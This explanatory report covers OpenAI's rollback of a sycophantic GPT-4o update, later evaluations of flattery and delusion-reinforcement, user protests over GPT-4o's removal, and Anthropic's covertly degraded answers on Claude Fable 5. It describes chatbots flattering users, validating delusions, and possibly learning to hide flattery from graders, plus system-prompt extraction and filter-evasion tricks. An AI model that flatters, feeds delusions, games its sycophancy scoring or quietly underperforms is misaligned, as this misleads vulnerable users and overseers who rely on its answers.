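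### Why OpenAI released it

Engineers made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. A version known internally as HH did best. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team in charge of ChatGPT by then treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure of success.

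OpenAI's offline tests, which put a fixed set of questions to the model, also generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress rather than to block a release.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. This is hard to excuse, because its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, included an instruction not to flatter people. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI had not finished its own.

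The warning came from what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length before its release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's own account is milder. It wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. By both accounts, OpenAI knew that some of its experts were uneasy. It released HH because the users in the trial liked it, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

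Nolan quoted a plausible guess from Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, about how the trial went wrong. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original Coca-Cola in taste tests and then flopped. A flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but people tire of flattery when they get it every time. If users had tired of it during the trial, the daily return rate might have fallen, but it rose. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it makes them feel clever, and the return rate includes both groups.

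### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began sending the new version to users |
| Friday 25 April | It finished the rollout, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o had improved in "both intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday 26 April | OpenAI monitored early use and feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | It concluded that the model was misbehaving, decided to go back to the previous version, and edited the system prompt late that night |
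| Monday 28 April | It began the rollback, while staff gathered to work out the cause |
| Tuesday 29 April | By the afternoon all free users had the earlier version, and paying users were due to follow that day |
| Friday 2 May | It published its longer explanation |

The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better handling of memories and scientific problems, along with "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded. Users complained right away. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (flatters excessively) and had promised a fix. On Sunday he called the latest updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promised some fixes that day and others during the week.

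Altman acknowledged the flattery about a day after the rollout ended, and the company decided on Sunday that it was bad enough to reverse the update. That is a fairly short delay for a product with 500 million weekly users. The company spent about half of the four days between the end of the rollout and the end of the rollback deciding to reverse the update, and the rest reversing it.

### A new prompt first, then the old version

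OpenAI edited the system prompt first because it could do so in one night. Willison (2025) compared the old and new wording, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said at the time that the update's original system prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found "an antidote". That diagnosis was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers noted that it had been in the prompt since long before the flattery began. The new wording probably still helped. OpenAI wrote that the edit was meant to remove much of the harm quickly, but published no figures on how well it worked.

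A system prompt has limited effect on behaviour that comes from training. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing during its troubles in 2023, pointed out that once developers have trained a model to flatter, the habit is in the weights and they can't simply switch it off. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on a later model, states more generally that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. Joanne Jang, head of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, told users on Reddit that prompts were too blunt for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

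Restoring the old weights removed everything the new training had put in, so OpenAI didn't need to know which part had caused the problem. The company began the rollback while staff were still investigating, and published its fuller diagnosis four days later. Correcting HH by retraining would have required the diagnosis first, then a new round of training and tests.

Even so, the return took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems, and it moved free users before paying ones. The company can undo other kinds of change much faster. In July 2025, faulty code disrupted ChatGPT's search feature for around 35 minutes before a rollback restored it, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). A model version is probably slower to swap because the weights are very large files that each server has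 to load before it can answer anyone. If OpenAI moved too many servers at once, the rest might not be able to handle hundreds of millions of users. Going back to an old version is also a release, and can go wrong like any other.

By rolling back the update, OpenAI lost the improvements in memory and scientific problem-solving listed in its release notes. It also gave up the version that users in the trial had come back to more often, which was slightly harder than withdrawing something nobody liked. Jang said some users had enjoyed the outgoing personality, especially for brainstorming. But by Sunday ChatGPT had become a joke online, and keeping HH would have been embarrassing whatever the trial had found.

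OpenAI returned to GG, the version it had released in late March, because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GG was also rather sycophantic. According to the system card, OpenAI adjusted the system prompt for the version that remained in service, so users did not get back exactly the ChatGPT of early April.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

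OpenAI announced changes to its release process in both of its explanations. Several are easy to check, and the most important is not.

| Promise | What OpenAI has done |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Test how well models follow the Model Spec | Built a suite of tests covering the whole document |
| Let users choose among several default personalities | Offered a choice by October 2025 |
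| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Published short notes on many small updates, mostly without limitations |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" trial for some updates | Mentioned none in its release notes up to May 2026 |
| Block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good | Hard to see from outside |

Besides testing for sycophancy, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to avoid it by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These large improvements may overstate the change if the score used in training resembles the one used in evaluation, because the model could have learned to avoid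 only the flattery that OpenAI's scoring detects. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had raised a similar worry in an interview with Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. He said that a company trying to train flattery out of a model might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

OpenAI's broader tests show a more modest improvement. Its Alignment Blog reported that GPT-4o followed the Model Spec in 72% of test cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84%. The models that reason at length before answering scored somewhat higher, with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover personality and tone, which OpenAI's older safety tests mostly left out. Most of the gain came with GPT-5, and the Instant models still departed from the Model Spec in about one case in six.

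The company also began to test for problems it had admitted neglecting. In May 2025 it was studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT but did not use that research in release decisions. For an update that October, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by between 65% and 80%, and published results from new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing a safety report with an update to an existing model, GPT-5.6, including its first dedicated tests for users under 18. It had published no comparable report with HH.

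The release notes have improved less. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to explain the known limitations of its updates, and it did so the following month in an entry on voice mode, which warned users of odd changes in pitch and occasional sounds resembling adverts. But the entry for an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 is a single sentence about tone and teaser-style phrases, and the entries for similar updates in February and May that year don't discuss known flaws in the models' answers either. They describe what OpenAI meant to improve, as the note for HH did.

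The remaining promise is to let human judgement block a release. Such a rule would have stopped HH, but outsiders normally can't tell whether staff have rejected a version, because they see only the ones OpenAI releases. The pressure that favoured HH remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. OpenAI can pursue that goal and still listen to its testers, but it is bound to face a choice like the one over HH again.

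### A rollback without a public outcry

On 6 June 2025, six weeks after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI announced that it was also rolling back a version of another model, o4-mini. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI withdrew it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which filters attach to requests or answers that may break OpenAI's rules.

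The announcement was one sentence long and did not explain what had set off the filters. The new version may have written more forbidden material, or it may have written harmless text that the filters mistook for it. In *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, one user described asking the model to rewrite something it had generated and getting flagged repeatedly without understanding why. The user then abandoned the conversation.

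Most people probably react to a minor fault by abandoning the conversation. Thousands may do so without anyone complaining publicly, but automated monitoring is useful because the number of flags will still rise. The case shows that OpenAI is able and willing to find and reverse a faulty update without a scandal. It is a small case, though, because OpenAI had little reason to defend a change in the length of answers.

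The monitoring worked because OpenAI already had filters that responded to whatever went wrong. In April it had nothing similar for flattery, and its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Users noticed the problem instead, and they could do so because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. Subtler flattery might have pleased users both in the A/B test and after release.

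Faults that neither trigger a filter nor make people laugh can last longer. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at two settings because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting as well, which people choose when they want more careful work. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. It had replaced an entire model version in about four days in April 2025, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the delay.

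Monitoring of this kind would help less after a deliberate relaxation. OpenAI had no reason to expect more flags from a change to the length of o4-mini's answers, so the increase was a sign that something was wrong. A company that loosens a restriction on purpose expects some increase, and may also have loosened the filter whose flags it counts. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filters on Fable 5 in August 2026, it wanted them to catch fewer requests, so a lower count could not show whether dangerous requests were now getting through. A company needs another way to find that harm, such as having people review a sample of the conversations that the filters let pass.

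## What the ChatGPT rollback left in place

The rollback of April 2025 did not remove all of ChatGPT's flattery, because GG, the March version that OpenAI restored, also flattered people. When Sam Altman admitted the problem on 27 April, he attributed it to "the last couple of" updates, which were GG and HH, the version OpenAI was about to withdraw. Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed this out in November 2025, and noted that GG was once again the default for hundreds of millions of people a day.

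OpenAI told users on 29 April that they now had a version "with more balanced behavior". That was probably true compared with HH, and the company said it was still testing other fixes.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI instead went back to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024. Going back that far would probably have removed more of the flattery. But the newsletter gives no source, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported the internal name of the restored version and why OpenAI chose it. OpenAI's explanation, which Willison quoted at length, also describes a return to the previous version. GG came out after the November version, so the November version was not the previous one. The newsletter may have confused the model inside ChatGPT with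 a dated version that OpenAI offered to outside developers.

### Good and bad changes in the same version

OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. It could not remove only the flattery and keep those gains, because training adjusts a model's weights together and no separate part of the file holds either.

Suppose a company releases version 1 of a chatbot, then version 2, which is better at maths and somewhat more flattering, then version 3, which has a better memory and flatters people constantly. When users complain, the company can go back to version 2 and lose the memory improvement, or to version 1 and lose the maths improvement as well. Users would prefer a model with the better maths, the better memory and version 1's honesty, but nobody has trained one. The company would have to build, test and release it as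 version 4, which might have faults of its own.

A rollback therefore takes more away from users the further back it goes. When OpenAI returned from HH to GG, users lost improvements they had enjoyed for a few days. Going back past GG would also have removed improvements they had enjoyed for a month.

A company could reduce the problem by putting fewer changes into each update. OpenAI had tested its April changes separately before combining them, so it could have released some of them on their own. But each release would have needed its own tests, and one update already took "a tremendous amount of effort", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

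Bundling changes together would cause the same problem if a company relaxed restrictions deliberately. If one update trained a model both to refuse fewer requests and to be better at science, the company could not restore the old refusals by rollback without losing the scientific gains. If it had loosened a filter or a usage cap instead, it could tighten that again and keep the better model. A company that wants to be able to reverse a relaxation would therefore be better off releasing it separately from other changes, and outside the model's weights if possible.

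### ChatGPT in May 2025

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, tested ChatGPT's behaviour after the rollback. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), posted on 8 May, Adler also asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Tangermann reported in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* that Adler concluded the problems were "far from fixed" and that the company might "have even over-corrected".

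Both could be true at once, since a chatbot might praise a bad plan in one conversation and contradict a sensible user in the next. OpenAI had added an instruction against flattery to a model whose weights still favoured it, which could plausibly produce this mixture. That mixture would also make the model hard to test, because the result would depend on which conversations the tester tried. Adler wrote, "Have we really tested all the variations that matter?"

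Tangermann, an editor at the technology site Futurism, described informal trials from the same month that were consistent with this. ChatGPT called a business peeling other people's oranges "such a quirky and fun idea!" and responded enthusiastically when the user said they had quit a job to pursue it. It was more critical of a plan for people to post their spare coins to a central office that would share them out, warning that postage could cost more than the coins were worth. It also firmly warned a Reddit user who wanted to match people's spare lids with other people's jars not to resign.

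These were single conversations, and ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, so they are weak evidence of how often it flattered people. But the reply about oranges could easily have come from HH. Whatever the rate was, people who used ChatGPT in May could not rely on it to tell them that an idea was bad.

### A slower change on Reddit

HH was a sudden change, but the number of people using ChatGPT as a therapist, friend or partner had been rising gradually for about a year. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, traced this rise in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. The posts came from the Reddit forum where ChatGPT's users talk to each other, the largest body of public evidence on the subject in this case.

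The team used software to find topics in the posts rather than choosing them in advance. The software converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into recurring components, found 128 features. A language model then described each feature, for example as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy", and marked which posts had it. The team discarded features that were too general, too rare or about matters such as image generation, which left 86.

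For each of these, they plotted the share of posts over time and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a bend only if it appeared in at least half of the resamples. The lines for therapy and emotional attachment both bent upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month OpenAI released HH. Posts about therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both.

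The timing suggests that GPT-4o caused the rise but doesn't establish it, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that it did. OpenAI had also introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024. The method let the lines change slope only on release dates, so it might have assigned a change that began a few weeks earlier to the GPT-4o launch. Reddit's users are younger, more male and better educated than the general population, and people post about what seems new or moving to them. OpenAI's economists found in September 2025 that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

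More therapy posts do not necessarily mean more harm, either. A fifth of the therapy posts included a personal story about ChatGPT's benefits, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Some people had no affordable alternative and found the chatbot patient and helpful.

If the rise did begin with GPT-4o itself, no rollback available in April 2025 would have reversed it. GG was ten months newer than the original GPT-4o. OpenAI would have had to return to the model before GPT-4o and lose almost a year of improvements.

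### Could monitoring have caught it by October 2024?

Dai and colleagues argue that someone watching the forum could have seen the change as it happened. They tested this by running a monitoring system through the old posts in order, giving it only the posts written up to each day. It began with 64 features learned from the first 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. When the error in describing new posts was more than 5% higher than for old ones, the system learned a new set of features from all the posts so far, which happened only three times.

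The system also tested whether chosen features had grown by more than 5% over their earlier level. Repeating ordinary statistical tests every day produces more and more false alarms, so the team used tests designed for continual checking and set the chance of any false alarm at 10%. The first alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew HH.

This is good evidence that the growth was visible in public data by then, but finding it took some hindsight. The researchers picked out therapy by hand, knowing what had happened later. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, and they concede that it might not have seemed important. The therapy alert came from the features learned in April 2024. Those learned in early 2023 never produced one because they represented therapy too poorly.

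The alert also concerned the number of people writing about therapy, so OpenAI would not have learned from it that the chatbot was encouraging anyone's delusions. A company could reasonably have read it as a sign that people found the product useful.

OpenAI also had some awareness of the subject. Its safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, had a section on emotional reliance. The Washington Post ran a story about therapy with chatbots on 25 October, four days before the alert. That autumn, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used ChatGPT most. Altman wrote in August 2025 that the company had been tracking the issue closely "for the past year or so".

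An alert in October 2024 would have given OpenAI useful information about how fast this use was growing. But it might not have changed much, since OpenAI was still not using its own research on emotional reliance in its release decisions in May 2025.

### A fault noticed in two days and one that took months

OpenAI needed only two days to decide to withdraw HH, whose crude flattery had reached everyone at once.

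The more serious trouble had begun earlier, in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a surprising number of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked senior staff to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to the problem. OpenAI released GG and then HH over the following weeks.

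Gradual change is hard to spot when a company compares each version only with the one before, as in an A/B test. If five hypothetical updates in a row each made a chatbot 10% more flattering, no single comparison would look alarming, but the last version would be about 61% more flattering than the original. OpenAI had no sycophancy test it could have used to compare its fifth major GPT-4o update with the first.

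The people worst affected were also unlikely to complain, because a person who believes the chatbot has no reason to report a fault. One was Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula powerful enough to break the internet. According to Fortune (2025), Brooks had no history of mental illness and believed this for around three weeks, then stopped with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. OpenAI could have found such conversations by looking for them, but in early 2025 it was not searching for signs of psychological distress.

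In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. There were probably more cases, because journalists can find only the ones people tell them about. But with 800 million weekly users, some of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT. The total also combines different versions of the model. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT since March, before HH existed. The figure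 therefore doesn't show how many people would have been safe if OpenAI had rolled back past GG.

OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. It also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures include everyone who showed the signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed, and they describe the period after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. They suggest that a problem too rare for most users to notice could still involve a very large number of people.

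### The repair in GPT-5

OpenAI eventually dealt with much of this by releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 100 days after free users got GG back. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Because it was a new model, OpenAI could make these changes without giving up its gains in maths and coding.

OpenAI's own sycophancy scores had shown an improvement, and outside testers found one too. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than a generic referral to a crisis line. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found GPT-5 significantly better in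 simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detail. The team, mostly at Princeton University, had another language model, Kimi K2, play a person drifting into a conspiracy theory, a delusion or pseudoscience, instead of scripting the user's side. Each of 14 opening messages began a 20-turn conversation with GPT-4o and with GPT-5, in both the ChatGPT app and the API, making 56 conversations in all. In the app, research assistants copied the messages by hand. Two people graded every reply for four kinds of good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

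In the app, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, followed by a fake official denial. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a person in trouble would need it more.

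GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply, more often than it disagreed. When the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then claimed to be typing from an ambulance and later from a hospital, GPT-5 kept responding encouragingly, as though nothing were odd.

The study is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours, but switching between graders did not change the main results. A larger limitation is that Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o after GPT-5 had come out, by which time OpenAI may have changed it. In their tests, GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. This may be because OpenAI had begun sending sensitive conversations in the app to models that reason at length before answering. If so, the company had made an old model safer by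 changing the system around it.

GPT-5 itself changed during the autumn while keeping the same name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October with an earlier benchmark that used the same prompts in mid-August. The model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. OpenAI's October update on mental health may account for some of the difference. A company could as easily make a model worse without renaming it, so outsiders who want to know whether a fix has lasted would have to keep testing the model.

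Not all other companies had made a similar fix. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a delusional user and found that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to calm the conversation down, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

Many ChatGPT users disliked GPT-5 and wanted GPT-4o back. In the week after the switch, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT that expressed frustration with GPT-5, objected to losing GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. These made up 27.2% of the subreddit's posts that week, and at least 406 of the 1,332 involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. People had used HH for only a few days when OpenAI withdrew it, but by August 2025 some had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year.

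## Restrictions changed within days after users complained

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users. People who liked GPT-4o's manner were left with a more restrained chatbot. They protested, and OpenAI relented within days.

### The return of GPT-4o

Altman promised on 8 August that subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and on 12 August he wrote that it was back in the menu for all paying users. Free users stayed on GPT-5. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for outside developers, so bringing it back took little work.

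In April OpenAI went back to earlier weights to get rid of flattery. In August it used much the same method to bring back a model that flattered people more than its replacement did. A company that keeps its old versions can undo changes that reduce flattery as well as changes that increase it.

The protest on X used the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made with the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers checked every post against ten thematic categories that could overlap, and they agreed closely. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. About 59% fitted none of the ten categories. One user ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a "partner" and called its removal without notice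 a huge blow. Another mourned a companion called Rui, who the user believed could not exist on any other model.

Lai also examined why disappointment had turned into demands about users' rights. Software scored each post's wording about losing a choice from 0, for none, to 3, for coercive words such as "forced", and searched for talk of rights, consent or having a say. Such talk appeared in about 15% of posts scoring 0 to 2 and 52% of those scoring 3. Talk of friendship and grief showed no similar rise.

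That is decent evidence that the two kinds of language go together among people who felt coerced. But only 31 posts scored 3, so the jump depends on 16 of them, and someone who writes "forced" is probably already thinking about rights. Lai treats the finding as an association and calls the jump suggestive. The sample also includes only people who used the campaign's hashtag, so it can't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users minded the change.

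Lai explains why these people protested instead of moving to a rival, using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an organisation and staying to complain. Someone who believes that a companion exists only inside GPT-4o can't take it to another company, so complaining is the only option left. Users of Replika, a companion app, described similar grief and betrayal in 2023, when its maker removed erotic role-play.

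Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analyzed a much larger set, 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI chatbots. They used a language model to classify posts about particular models as positive, neutral or negative, then compared the periods before and after each release. They found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released that November. By then paying users had had GPT-4o back for three months, and GPT-5.1 was itself warmer in tone, so the recovery can't be credited to either change alone. Opinion of OpenAI had also been getting worse for years, with the share of negative posts rising from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025.

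On 15 August, eight days after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI said it was also making that model warmer and friendlier because people had found it too formal. It said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. A small change of tone may well be harmless, but OpenAI had also judged its April update harmless before releasing it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after bringing it back. It gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, which would still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its date. By then it had made its newer models warmer and let people adjust their tone, so users could still get some of what they had liked about GPT-4o.

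### The loosening of October 2025

OpenAI had meanwhile tightened ChatGPT in other ways. After the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager who died in April, sued the company in late August, it introduced parental controls and began sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models. On 14 October Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He announced that the company would relax the restrictions in most cases, saying it had dealt with the serious issues and could now do so safely.

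Altman promised that within weeks users would be able to choose a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. He also promised that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, once it could better tell adults from children.

In a "Code Orange" message that month, Nick Turley told staff that OpenAI was facing the greatest pressure from rivals it had ever faced, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That doesn't prove that Altman loosened the restrictions to win users back. Treating adults as adults is a respectable reason, and a chatbot that becomes guarded whenever someone mentions sadness is annoying and possibly unkind. But loosening the restrictions also made commercial sense, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

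Altman's post gave no evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the serious issues. Later that month the company published figures showing that an update made with mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Whether that justified loosening the restrictions depends on how bad the remaining responses were and how much the restrictions hindered other users.

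OpenAI delivered the friendlier personality on 12 November with GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default. Adult content was much harder to deliver. OpenAI missed its December date, moved the feature to the first quarter of 2026, and put it on hold indefinitely in March. A company can change a model's tone in an ordinary update and easily correct a mistake. To offer erotica, OpenAI needed a reliable way to keep children out, and failing at that would have caused a much worse scandal.

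### Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Users saw a notice whenever its filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry passed a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. But the system card, the 319-page safety report published with the model, described another restriction that Anthropic would not tell users it was applying. If a request seemed aimed at developing frontier models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well.

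Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, whose examples of restricted work included designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's prompt before the model processed it, by adding a steering vector (a list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in some direction) to the model's internal calculations, or by using a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

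The restriction had a safety rationale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but the people Anthropic most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break them. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that Anthropic later said its main targets were foreign adversaries, whom bans on individual accounts would hardly hinder.

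Anthropic hid the restriction to make it harder to evade. If someone asks Fable 5 for help with a training system and gets a notice that Opus has answered instead, they can reword the request and learn a little more from each notice about what the filter detects. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who claimed, perhaps jokingly, to get work past Fable's safeguards by adding "for safety reasons" every six words and never writing "improve". A company can make a visible filter harder to evade by also blocking many harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it unusually large for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. With a hidden filter, an evader can't easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, so Anthropic could aim the filter narrowly. This let it release the model sooner and with very few false alarms.

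This is an advantage, and most users would have been better off if the policy had worked as described and they had never heard of it. But they heard of it within hours of the release.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made the fullest case against the policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, however annoying, but thought that a model that becomes less capable without telling the user is "categorically misaligned". Lambert suggested that if a company may quietly weaken answers for a good cause, the next step could be a model that quietly manipulates a workplace it considers unsafe. Lambert also suspected Anthropic of protecting its lead over competitors, and asked why it hadn't built a classifier that openly downgraded requests about AI research.

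According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, other critics feared that academics would be unable to measure the model properly or use it for public-interest AI research. Benchmark scores are unreliable if the developer may have weakened some answers without saying so.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported two further objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought this would still advance the frontier and would concentrate power.

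Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's restriction was reasonable but its secrecy indefensible, because a hidden filter does damage far beyond the requests it affects. A user who gets a strange answer about machine learning can't tell whether Anthropic interfered. If a tenth of organisations start to wonder, that could do more harm than a visible filter that is triggered ten times as often. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is persuasive, since no individual user could check Anthropic's assurance that nearly everyone was unaffected.

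### What Anthropic changed

Late on Wednesday 10 June, about a day and a half after the release, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. In a statement to Wired that Willison quoted, it apologised and called its original decision "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June and listed the change at the front.

Anthropic kept the restriction. Its apps would now pass requests about frontier AI development from Fable 5 to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up an Opus model to answer instead. Affected users could now see what had happened, rephrase the request or report a mistake. It is less clear whether the answers would improve, because they would come from a normally working Opus 4.8 instead of a deliberately weakened Fable 5.

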